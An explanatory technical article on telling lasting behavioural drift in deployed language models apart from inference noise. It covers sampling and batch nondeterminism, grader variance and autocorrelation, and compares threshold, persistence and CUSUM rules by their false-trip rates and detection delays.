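# Telling behavioural drift from inference noise in deployed AI systems: thresholds, Kalman filters and their false-trip rates

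## What counts as drift, noise and a false trip

Behavioural drift is a lasting change in the way an AI system responds to the same inputs. Companies that build products on a language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, usually access the model through an online service. The developer can change the model at any time, and a change meant to improve one behaviour can make another worse. A monitor is a program that checks for drift by sending the system questions at regular intervals and reducing the answers to one number, the monitored statistic, such as a refusal rate, an accuracy or a distance between two sets of answers. When that number moves further than the monitor's rule allows, the monitor trips, meaning it reports that the system has changed.

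A language model's answers vary even when nobody has changed the model, so a measure of its behaviour fluctuates from day to day, and somebody has to decide how much fluctuation to accept. Engineers have long faced this problem with factory machines and tracking instruments, and their tools also apply here. These include fixed thresholds, running sums and the Kalman filter, which estimates a hidden quantity and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference between each new reading and the predicted one. Any of these can trip when nothing has changed or be slow to detect a real change.

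### An answer is a draw

A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, write it as

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

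where $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens when it is low and spreads it out when it is high. The software then picks a token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the same procedure for Claude. One different token early on can send the rest of the reply elsewhere, so a refusal and a full answer can both be live possibilities for the same prompt.

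A prompt has a distribution of possible answers, and each reply is one draw from it. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) bases monitoring on this distribution, which depends on the prompt and the history so far, as well as the model, the rule for picking tokens, any system that fetches documents, and the conditions of deployment. Drift is a lasting change in the distribution on fixed inputs, whatever the cause. Inference noise is the variation that remains while the system stays the same, and it comes from random sampling and from the hardware and software that serve the model. Hardware can contribute to either. Differences between answers are noise when requests land on different kinds of chip from day to day, as they always have, but a permanent move to new chips causes drift if it changes the distribution of answers.

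The system also includes the software, settings and instructions around the model. In March and April 2026, some users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning, and an added instruction to be brief. None of these changes affected the programming interface (API) through which other companies call the model. A monitor that sent its prompts straight to the API would therefore have correctly detected no drift, even though the system had drifted for Claude Code users.

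Published papers do not always use "drift" in this sense. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) gives two models identical prompts twenty or thirty times under ordinary conditions and calls the resulting spread "baseline behavioural drift", although by the definition above it is noise. *RADE* (2026) defines drift between successive versions as the probability that the same request leads to a different type of outcome, such as an answer or a refusal to answer. This works well if each version always gives the same type of outcome for a given request. If outcomes vary at random, the probability is above zero even for a system that has not changed. For example, a prompt with a 10% chance of refusal gives two different outcomes on two tries with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%.

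### Why a refusal rate can rise

Suppose the share of user requests that a system refuses each day rises from 10% to 14%. The system may have changed, users may have started asking for different things, or the rise may be due to chance.

The overall refusal rate is a weighted average, $\sum_x w_x p_x$, where $w_x$ is prompt $x$'s share of traffic and $p_x$ is the chance that the system refuses it. Drift changes the $p_x$, but a new mix of users also moves the average by changing the $w_x$. For example, a system that refuses 2% of ordinary requests and 50% of sensitive ones refuses 10% overall when one request in six is sensitive. If that share rises to one in four, the unchanged system refuses 14%.

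A probe panel is a fixed set of prompts that the monitor sends at every check. Because the mix of prompts stays the same, a change in users' habits cannot affect the results. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in effect ran a panel with two checks. They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of the same 1,000 numbers was prime, and accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Chance cannot explain the drop, because with 1,000 independent answers on each date it is about seventeen times its standard error.

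Results from a panel don't cover prompts outside it. *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a persistent set and a fresh one that reflects shifted demand. Averaging over the panel can also hide shifts on particular kinds of question. In a preliminary run for *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmful advice and found clear shifts on two kinds of question, while the overall score across seven kinds did not shift.

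User complaints are the other common source of warning, but they don't show which explanation is right. Anthropic wrote that the first reports of its 2025 faults were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and it used nearly the same words about Claude Code seven months later.

### A panel of 400 prompts

For example, if a monitor sends 400 prompts a day to a system whose true refusal rate is 10%, the recorded share of refusals will vary from day to day by chance.

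Each refusal scores 1 and every other reply scores 0. A score that equals 1 with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, here 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The average of $n$ independent scores has variance $p(1-p)/n$, which is also the diagonal term in the formula that Chauvin and colleagues give for repeated queries. With 400 prompts a day, the variance is 0.09/400 = 0.000225. Its square root is 0.015, so the standard deviation of the daily rate, sigma, is 1.5 percentage points. The system refuses 40 prompts a day on average, with a standard deviation of 6, and the rate is between 7% and 13% on about 95 days in 100.

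This assumes that every prompt has the same 10% chance of refusal and that the answers are independent. In real panels the chance varies between prompts, which reduces the noise. If the system always refuses 40 of the prompts and never refuses the other 360, the average is still 10% but it doesn't move. Almost all of the sampling noise comes from contested inputs, those on which the model's repeated answers split (the term also covers inputs on which graders disagree about the right answer). So 1.5 points is an upper limit on sampling noise if the answers are independent. If they aren't, the noise is usually larger. For example, a server fault that lasts a morning can push dozens of answers the same way, and the daily rate then swings by more than the formula allows.

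Kaplan describes an instrument's precision by the smallest change it would detect 80% of the time with a two-sided test at the 5% level, or 2.8 standard errors. For one day of the 400-prompt panel, measured against a known baseline of 10%, that is 4.2 percentage points. Real faults can be much smaller. The first bug in Anthropic's 2025 account initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model. Even if a fault affecting that share of the panel turned every affected answer into a refusal (the actual bug degraded answers in other ways), it would add only about three refusals a day to the usual forty, which is half a standard error. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

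### Why one high reading settles so little

Suppose the panel returns a refusal rate of 16% on a Monday, with 64 refusals instead of the usual 40. That is four sigma above normal, and sampling alone would produce such a reading on fewer than one day in five thousand, so something else has probably happened. It may be a transient spike, an unusual reading that disappears without any lasting change in the system, caused perhaps by one bad server. It may also be the first day of a stricter refusal policy. Monday's reading fits both explanations, but on Tuesday the rate would return to normal after a transient spike and stay high under a stricter policy.

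In *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, Chen and Liu (1993) consider four patterns that could explain an odd reading, including a one-off jump, a permanent shift in level and a change that fades away. They estimate the size of each from the odd reading and the readings after it. When the odd reading is the last in the series, every estimate equals the gap between the reading and its prediction, so the patterns can't be distinguished from the data. In a companion paper on forecasting, Chen and Liu (1993) found that there can still be too little information when the odd reading is merely near the end, and they took this as an argument for using human judgement.

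A monitoring rule can use only the readings it has so far. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) includes this limit in its definition of an alarm time. On the first day, a one-day spike and an equally large lasting shift produce identical data, so a rule that does not trip on the spike will not trip on the first day of the shift either. Every filter that damps spikes therefore also delays the detection of lasting shifts.

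The length of the delay depends on the size of the shift. If the true rate has moved from 10% to 16%, Tuesday's reading will centre on 16%, and a threshold of 13% will be wrong only a few times in a hundred. If it has moved to 11.5%, the old and new rates are one sigma apart, and the monitor must average sixteen days of readings to separate them equally well. Sending 1,600 prompts on Monday would shorten the wait by reducing the sampling noise, but it wouldn't help with the bad server, because more prompts on the same day measure the same disturbance more exactly.

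*Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* (Fearnhead and Rigaill, 2016) shows the same trade-off for shifts. Its method divides a series into stretches with a constant level. It adds a penalty $\beta$ for each new stretch and caps the loss from any single reading at $K$, so that one extreme value cannot create a new stretch. The paper proves that every stretch the method finds must be longer than $\beta/K$ readings. With a penalty of three times the cap, the method absorbs an isolated spike of any height, but it also tends to treat a genuine three-day change as a run of outliers. Whether a change counts as lasting therefore depends on the timescale. A six-hour fault is a spike to a daily panel and a sustained shift to one that runs every minute, so an operator has to decide how short a change is worth catching before choosing a rule.

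### Counting false trips

A false trip is a trip that occurs when the system has not changed. If the monitor trips because of the bad server on Monday, that is a false trip, even though the reading was real. The false-trip rate is how often false trips occur, and it needs a unit.

Kaplan's 5% significance level applies to one comparison, while *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 study of drift inside dialogues, sets its 5% target for a whole dialogue, within which a monitor may check at every turn. If the checks are independent and each has a false-trip probability $q$, the chance of at least one false trip in $m$ checks is $1-(1-q)^m$. At 5% per turn, a monitor would trip falsely in 92% of 50-turn dialogues. Keeping the rate to 5% per dialogue requires a rate of about 0.1% per turn. A service with 10,000 unchanged conversations a day would still have false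 trips in about 500 of them, which may be a lot.

The same arithmetic applies to the 400-prompt panel, with one check a day and a working life of three years:

| A false-trip rate of 5% per | Chance on each daily check | Average run length | Expected false trips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| check | 5% | 20 days | 18 |
| year | 0.014% | about 7,100 days | 0.05 |
| three-year lifetime | 0.005% | about 21,300 days | 0.02 |

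The first and last rows differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and a vendor could describe either monitor as having "a 5% false-trip rate".

The third column gives the average run length, the measure theorists prefer. It is the mean number of checks before a trip, or the mean time between false trips when nothing has changed. Xie and colleagues define the false-alarm rate as its reciprocal, and *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) uses the same definition of run length. The measure suits rules with memory, whose successive checks are not independent, because it doesn't require a separate probability for each check. Run lengths are skewed, so more than half fall below the mean. With independent checks and an average run length of 100 days, half of all first false trips arrive by day 69.

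Detection delay is the number of checks between the start of drift and the trip, and it has to be weighed against the false-trip rate. It also needs a unit. In a simulated run shown by Xie and colleagues, a running-sum rule takes 60 samples to detect a small shift, which they point out is two months for daily samples and one second at 60 samples a second. A lower limit would have caught the shift much sooner in the same run, but would also have caused a false trip at sample 112, before the shift began at sample 500. Testers can measure delay only if they know when the change began, so experiments use a positive control, a known change introduced on purpose.

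As false trips become rare, the shortest average delay any rule can achieve, taken over the least favourable starting time, approaches $\log(\text{average run length})/D$, a bound Xie and colleagues credit to Lai. The logarithm is natural, and $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the average evidence of change in one post-change reading. If the readings are roughly normal and the shift is $\delta$ sigmas, $D$ equals $\delta^2/2$. For the 400-prompt panel and a move from 10% to 11.5%, $D$ is 0.5, and making false trips ten times rarer adds about 4.6 days to the best possible rule's delay. The same improvement adds about a third of a day for a move to 16% and eighteen days for a move to 10.75%.

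## How much an unchanged model varies

The delays just given depend on how many sigmas a shift spans. In the 400-prompt example, sigma came from a formula that assumes answers vary only through random sampling and are independent of one another. Measurements on unchanged models show how far those assumptions hold.

### Noise by design

Part of the noise is deliberate, and the temperature setting controls it. Dividing one token's probability by another's in the sampling formula leaves

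$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \exp\left(\frac{z_i - z_j}{\tau}\right)$$

The odds between two tokens therefore depend only on the difference between their scores, divided by the temperature. If the top two tokens' scores are one unit apart, the higher-scoring token gets 73% of their combined probability at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 99.995% at 0.1. At a temperature of zero, the software picks the top-scoring token without sampling.

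Consistent answers at a low temperature do not show that a model strongly favours one answer. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that a model at temperature zero returns a single answer even when its distribution is widely spread. In a long chain of reasoning, the early tokens can also commit the model to an answer that is atypical of the distribution.

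### Noise at temperature zero

An unchanged model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero, which in theory should always produce the same text. In September 2025, Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. He asked Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. He got 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", so most of the 80 versions must have come from differences later in the text.

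The variation comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its kernels, the low-level routines that run on its chips, split up long sums differently for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so the same request produces slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the selected token can change.

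Engineers had often blamed the variation on parallel threads that finish in an unpredictable order. He argues that thread order does not affect a model's ordinary computation, and he found that the same matrix multiplication, repeated by itself, gave identical results every time. When he substituted kernels that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical, which is strong evidence for his explanation in that set-up. Fixing the random seed would not have made the replies identical, because a seed controls only the random draw (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

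These kernels are slower. In a test with a smaller model, He's improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode in SGLang, an open-source serving program. But *LLM-42* (2026) reports a substantial performance penalty and suggests this may be why engineers largely confine deterministic inference to debugging and verification. Anyone monitoring a commercial service should therefore expect batch noise.

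Prefix caching, like batching, can make an unchanged model's output vary. With this common feature, a server stores its calculations for the start of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested its effect on 80 multi-step tasks that required the model to use software tools, with requests sent one at a time at temperature zero. With caching off, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability, in all ten configurations. With caching on, the cached and recomputed versions of a task often diverged. For Qwen2.5-7B on one serving program, they diverged in 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and in 82.5% with weights compressed to four bits.

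Repeated runs with caching on could also differ, because the server reused stored material from earlier requests. At that program's default settings, between 20.0% and 28.7% of tasks came out differently on a second run, depending on the order of the tasks. In a separate test on school mathematics, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change in accuracy. This kind of noise would show up clearly in a monitor that compares texts word for word, but much less in one that tracks average accuracy.

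The underlying numerical differences are usually tiny. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 50 times each on four open models and four kinds of chip, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across the runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation grew with batch size and was similar across models and chips. Commercial services also show this variation. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks, and the tokens' log probabilities kept fluctuating around their averages. They write that sampling adds far more noise than this at ordinary temperatures.

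The effect on a test score can still be large in bad cases. Messing cites a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues in which the serving infrastructure alone gave accuracy a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points at temperature zero. *Same Request, Different Answer* found no net change, but the two results are compatible because a score can vary widely around a stable average.

### Prompts, repeats, graders and days

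Repeating each prompt more times reduces only some of the variation in a panel's score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) starts from the standard identity that the total variance of a score equals the variance between prompts' average scores plus the average variance between repeats of the same prompt. For scores of 0 and 1, the two parts add up to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the overall average.

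If the system never refuses 320 of the panel's 400 prompts and refuses each of the other 80 half the time, the overall refusal rate is still 10% and the total variance is still 0.09. Variation between repeats of the same prompt contributes 0.05 of this, because a fifth of the prompts have a variance of 0.25 each, and differences between prompts contribute the other 0.04. Because the panel is fixed, only the 0.05 contributes to day-to-day variation, so sigma is 1.12 percentage points instead of 1.5. Asking every prompt four times a day would halve sigma to 0.56. If the monitor drew 400 new prompts each day instead, four repeats would reduce sigma only from 1.5 to 1.15, and no number of repeats could bring it below 1.

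Wang measured both parts for many pairs of models on mathematics and programming tests. When two models answered the same questions at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, the noise from repeats was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On CRUXEval, a programming test, question noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and repeat noise was larger at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. Wang's data are all correctness scores, so the balance could differ for a refusal rate.

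Many monitored statistics also need a grader to score the answers, and the grader is often another language model. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, derive a formula for the variance of an average score that includes graders. For a large pool of possible graders, and with an extra term for disturbances that affect a whole day's answers, it becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{nm} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{grader}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{nmK} + \sigma^2_{\text{day}}$$

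for $n$ prompts, $m$ repeats of each and $K$ graders. Zhu and colleagues estimated the first four components on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation with 80 questions. Five models answered each question ten times, and the same five models graded every answer from 1 to 10. The estimates for three of them were:

| Source of variance | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | What reduces it |
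|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1.530 | 0.634 | 0.393 | More prompts |
| Repeats | 0.266 | 0.076 | 0.000 | More prompts or repeats |
| Graders | 0.947 | 0.339 | 0.427 | More graders |
| Everything else | 1.486 | 0.564 | 0.830 | More of any of them |

With 80 prompts, one answer per prompt and one grader, the formula divides every component except the grader component by 80, so the grader component makes up more than 94% of the total. Zhu and colleagues interpret the small figures for repeats as a sign that stronger models behave more consistently. Scores near the top of a ten-point scale also have less room to vary, so the same models might look less steady on a harder test.

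Scores vary less from day to day than the table suggests if a monitor keeps its prompts and grader fixed. Both then shift the score by the same amount every day, so the shift cancels when the monitor compares one day with another. The remaining variation comes from repeats, any randomness in the grading, and the day term.

Collecting more data on the same day reduces the other terms but not the day term. The models of Zhu and colleagues and of Messing omit it, so a monitor's operator has to estimate it. Suppose the panel with 80 contested prompts runs for some months on an unchanged system, and the daily rate has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, where sampling alone would give 1.12. Variances add, so the day term has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.5^2 - 1.12^2}$, or 1 point. Four repeats of each prompt would reduce the daily rate's standard deviation only to 1.15 points. An operator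 who overlooked the day term and set a limit at three times the sampling figure of 1.12 would have false trips on 2.5% of days, about nine times the expected 0.27%.

This estimate requires at least two answers per prompt on the same day, to show how much of the variation comes from sampling. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks. The study ran everything three times because a noise floor cannot be computed from a single run.

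### When neighbouring readings resemble each other

Readings are autocorrelated when those close together in time resemble each other more than those far apart. Any disturbance that lasts through more than one check can cause this, such as a three-day server fault or a week of heavy traffic. The leftover cache in *Same Request, Different Answer* may also cause it on a smaller scale, because one request affects the arithmetic of the next.

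Monitors can also create autocorrelation. The detectors in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* use the average of a quality score over the last 20 turns of a dialogue. Successive averages share 19 of their 20 values, so their correlation is 0.95 even if the turns are independent.

Autocorrelation does most damage to rules that pool readings. Let $\phi$ be the correlation between neighbouring readings, and suppose it fades to $\phi^2$ at two steps, $\phi^3$ at three, and so on. The average of $k$ readings then has variance

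$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{k}\right)\phi^j\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when readings are independent. It is 2.43 for a seven-day average with $\phi = 0.5$, so the average fluctuates 1.56 times as much as the usual formula implies. An operator who uses that formula to set the limit for a weekly average at three standard errors expects a false trip in one week out of 370, but the true rate is about one week in 18. Running sums and moving averages such as CUSUM and EWMA also pool readings, so the same error affects them.

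A threshold on single readings is less vulnerable to autocorrelation. If the operator knows the true sigma, autocorrelation bunches the false trips together without changing the share of days on which they occur. If the operator instead estimates sigma from the differences between neighbouring readings, as factory control charts often do, the estimate is too low because autocorrelation shrinks those differences. With $\phi = 0.5$ the estimate is 71% of the true sigma, so a supposed three-sigma limit gives false trips on 3.4% of days instead of 0.27%.

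The safest remedy is to set the limit from readings of an unchanged system, kept in their original order. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* does this with simulated dialogues of constant difficulty, choosing the most sensitive threshold that meets its 5% false-trip target per dialogue. The calibration data overlap in the same way as the live data, so the threshold already allows for the correlation. This is harder for a daily panel because an operator who wants one false trip a year would need several years of readings without drift to check the rate directly.

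### Contested inputs

For an answer that the model gives with probability $p$, the variance $p(1-p)$ peaks at 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and is only 0.0196 when $p = 0.98$. Keeping only the inputs with steady answers would reduce this noise, but those inputs also respond less to drift.

To see why, write the probability in terms of its log-odds, $\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For a choice between two tokens, the log-odds are simply the gap between their scores divided by the temperature, which makes them a natural scale for a small change to the model. Solving for $p$ gives $p = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$, and differentiating gives

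$$\frac{dp}{d\ell} = p(1-p)$$

A small shift $\varepsilon$ in the log-odds therefore moves the probability by about $p(1-p)\,\varepsilon$. The standard deviation of one reply is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the ratio of signal to noise is

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The signal grows faster than the noise as $p$ approaches 0.5, which makes the noisiest inputs the most informative ones as well. For a shift of 0.1 in the log-odds:

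| Probability of the answer | Change in the probability | Standard deviation of one reply | Replies needed for a shift of three standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 points | 50 points | 3,600 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 points | 30 points | 10,000 |
| 0.98 | 0.2 points | 14 points | about 46,000 |

A filter that gives less weight to contested inputs because they are noisy would thus discard much of the evidence of a small drift.

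The argument assumes that drift shifts the log-odds of all inputs by similar amounts. But a new safety rule might make a model go from almost never refusing one kind of request to almost always refusing it, without changing how it handles other requests. Prompts that used to get steady responses would best detect such a change, because a single refusal would be surprising. A panel meant to catch both kinds of drift needs these steady prompts as well as prompts whose responses vary.

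The gain also applies only to sampling noise. Fu and colleagues found that rounding differences disturb the raw scores by about the same amount whatever the token's probability, but the probabilities vary noticeably only in the middle range. This roughly matches the derivative, $p(1-p)$, although they describe the variation as flat between 0.1 and 0.9, and the derivative at either end of that range is only 36% of its peak. If batch size disturbs the log-odds by a random amount, a contested input magnifies that disturbance exactly as much as it magnifies drift, so the ratio between the two stays the same.

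Questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong can be rare. Before choosing its panel, the LiveNerf project put 2,336 test questions to Claude Opus 5.5 four times each, and the model got about 97% of them either always right or always wrong (NinjaHawk, 2026, *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*). But four tries can miss inconsistent answers, because a question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time will come out right on all four tries about two times in three.

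### Bad questions and inconsistent graders

Some questions get mixed results because they are faulty. NinjaHawk reviewed 80 questions chosen for their mixed results and found that eight answer keys looked wrong and around 30 questions were ambiguous. Both shares are probably much lower in the full set, because selecting for mixed results also selects for questions that are hard to grade.

If a question's answer key is wrong, its score falls when the model improves. If eight questions in 80 have wrong keys and their scores fall by as much as the others rise, the average shows only four-fifths of the true improvement. An ambiguous question has two defensible answers, and a model that comes to prefer the other one has drifted without becoming better or worse. Its score still rises or falls, depending on which answer is in the key. A monitor that compares the distribution of answers with an earlier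 one avoids both problems because it needs no key, but it cannot show whether the model improved.

When a test has no answer key, a grader has to judge the answers, and AI graders do not always give the same answer the same score. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored the same answers to 29 questions 50 times. Differences between repeated scores of the same answers made up 44.7% of the variance. GPT-4.1-mini was more consistent than the older GPT-4o-mini, and stronger graders may be more consistent still.

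Different graders also score the same output differently. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models scored the same set of calls on several qualities, and on average only 34.4% of the variance in the scores came from differences between the calls. The rest came from some models scoring higher than others overall and from disagreements about particular calls. In Zhu and colleagues' data, Qwen 2.5 7B's answers on MT-Bench averaged 8.39 out of 10 when a Llama model graded them and 5.99 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

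Messing found that graders were also the largest source of variance in safety ratings. He had three AI graders rate 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and graders' disagreements about particular answers for another 16.7%. The disagreement was concentrated in borderline answers, about 6% of the total, which are contested inputs in the second sense of the term. Variation between repeats accounted for less than 0.5%, because averaging over many answers cancels out most of the random noise. Messing reports that repeat noise is large for individual answers, so his results are compatible with *The Coin Flip Judge?*.

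Using the same grader throughout removes most of this problem until the grader changes. Replacing Llama with Claude as the grader in Zhu and colleagues' test would have lowered Qwen's average by 2.4 points with no change to Qwen, and any reasonable monitor would have tripped. An AI grader that runs on a commercial service can drift like any other model, and the monitored statistic alone would not show whether the grader or the monitored model had changed.

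*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains why more analysis of the same scores cannot solve this. With one grader and one wording of its instructions, the grader's errors merge with real differences between the answers, and no statistic can separate them afterwards, so the operator needs extra data. An inexpensive way to get some is to keep the answers from the first day and have the grader score them again at every check. Those answers cannot change, so if their scores move by more than the grader's usual random variation, the grader has drifted. A second grader from another developer can also reveal some of the first grader's consistent errors, but not those that both share.

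## Thresholds, persistence rules and cumulative sums in theory

Once an operator knows how much an unchanged system varies, the monitor needs a rule for deciding when a reading is too unusual. Xie writes such rules in a common form, in which the monitor computes a statistic from the readings so far and trips the first time that statistic passes a limit. The statistic can be today's reading alone, or it can also take earlier readings into account.

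The 400-prompt panel can serve to compare three rules. Its refusal rate is normally 10%, or 40 refusals a day, with a sigma of 1.5 percentage points, or 6 refusals. For a day with refusal rate $x_t$, let

$$y_t = \frac{x_t - 10}{1.5}$$

be the number of sigmas above the baseline. The rules below trip only on a rise. The calculations assume that the readings are independent and roughly normal, and that the operator knows the baseline and sigma exactly. Autocorrelation would make false trips more frequent for the rules that pool readings.

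### A limit at three sigma

The simplest rule trips when a single reading is more than 3 sigma above the baseline, which here means more than 58 refusals. It descends from the control charts that Walter Shewhart devised for factories. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, traces the field of change detection back to those charts.

A normal reading exceeds 3 sigma with probability 0.00135, so the average run length is 1/0.00135, or 741 days. After a lasting shift of $\delta$ sigmas, a reading trips the threshold if it is more than $3-\delta$ sigmas above its new average. For a shift of one sigma, from 10% to 11.5%, the daily chance of a trip is 2.3% and the mean delay is 44 days. For a shift of three sigmas, the daily chance is one half and the mean delay is two days.

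The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives run lengths of 370.40 and 43.89 for the same limit applied in both directions. A two-sided rule has twice as many false trips, so 370.40 agrees with the one-sided figure of 741. The second figure is almost the same for a one-sided rule, because a system whose refusals have risen almost never gives a reading 3 sigma too low. Refusal counts have a slightly longer upper tail than a normal distribution, and if every prompt has the same 10% chance of refusal, the true run length before a false trip for this panel is nearer 600 days than 741.

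The rule's weakness is that it uses only the current reading, as Bourazas explains in university lecture slides. After a one-sigma shift, 84% of readings lie above the old baseline. Anyone looking at a graph would see this within a few weeks, but the rule does not use this pattern. Lowering the limit to 2 sigma cuts the delay from 44 days to 6, but then a false trip occurs every 44 days.

### Three high readings in a row

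Many engineers deal with spikes by requiring an unusual reading to persist. Suppose the monitor trips only after three readings in a row above 2 sigma. If each reading has probability $p$ of being above the limit, the mean wait for the first run of three is

$$\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{p^2} + \frac{1}{p^3}$$

On an unchanged system $p$ is 0.02275, and the sum is about 87,000 days, or 238 years. After a three-sigma shift $p$ is 0.84 and the mean delay is 4.3 days. But after a one-sigma shift $p$ is only 0.16 and the mean delay is 296 days, because most readings still fall below the limit and each one resets the count to zero.

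That delay is partly due to an extremely low false-trip rate, which few operators need. With the limit at 1.25 sigma, the three-in-a-row rule has a false trip about every 950 days and detects a one-sigma shift in 24 days on average. A single-reading threshold with a similar false-trip rate takes about 52 days to detect the same shift. A persistence rule can therefore detect small shifts faster than a threshold if the operator lowers the limit to compensate for the extra condition.

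An operator can instead add a persistence rule to an existing threshold, so that either can cause a trip. Factories have long done this with the Western Electric rules, a set of suspicious patterns that includes long runs on one side of the baseline. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, these additions dramatically shorten the time between false trips. For example, an unchanged system produces seven readings in a row above the baseline every 254 days on average, even though such a run looks like strong evidence of a change.

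### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence. E. S. Page proposed it in 1954, and Bartroff and Tartakovsky also credit him with measuring such rules by their average run lengths. The total starts at zero and follows

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + y_t - k)$$

where $k$ is the allowance, which the monitor subtracts from every reading. The monitor trips when $S_t$ passes a limit $h$. On an unchanged system the allowance pulls the total down by $k$ a day on average, and the maximum stops it from going below zero, so a long quiet period cannot build up credit that would hide a later rise.

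With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, the rule is easy to state in refusals. Each day the monitor adds the number of refusals above 43, or subtracts the number below, and it trips when the total passes 30. In sigmas, a week of readings might go as follows:

| Day | Refusals | Sigmas above baseline | After the allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 37 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 46 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
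| Wednesday | 52 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Thursday | 49 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Friday | 40 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Saturday | 55 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Sunday | 52 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 (trip) |

No reading reached 3 sigma, and Friday's was exactly normal, so neither the threshold rule nor the persistence rule would have tripped. Friday's reading would have reset a count of consecutive high readings to zero, but it lowered the cumulative sum by only half a sigma.

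The total also gives a rough estimate of the new refusal rate. It last rose from zero on Tuesday, and the six readings since then average 49 refusals, which suggests a rate of 12.25%. This estimate can include readings from before the change. In a worked example in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the average of a simulated process rises from 50 to about 56.5 after the seventh reading, a shift of 1.3 sigma. CUSUM trips at the twelfth reading, although none of the fifteen readings passes 3 sigma. The total had been above zero since the second reading, so the estimate includes six readings from before the shift and comes out low, at 55.19.

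The average run lengths of the three rules, in days, are:

| Lasting shift | New refusal rate | One reading above 3 sigma | Three in a row above 2 sigma | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 741 | about 87,000 | 931 |
| 0.5 sigma | 10.75% | 161 | about 3,600 | 38 |
| 1 sigma | 11.5% | 44 | 296 | 10.4 |
| 2 sigma | 13% | 6.3 | 14 | 4.0 |
| 3 sigma | 14.5% | 2.0 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 4 sigma | 16% | 1.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

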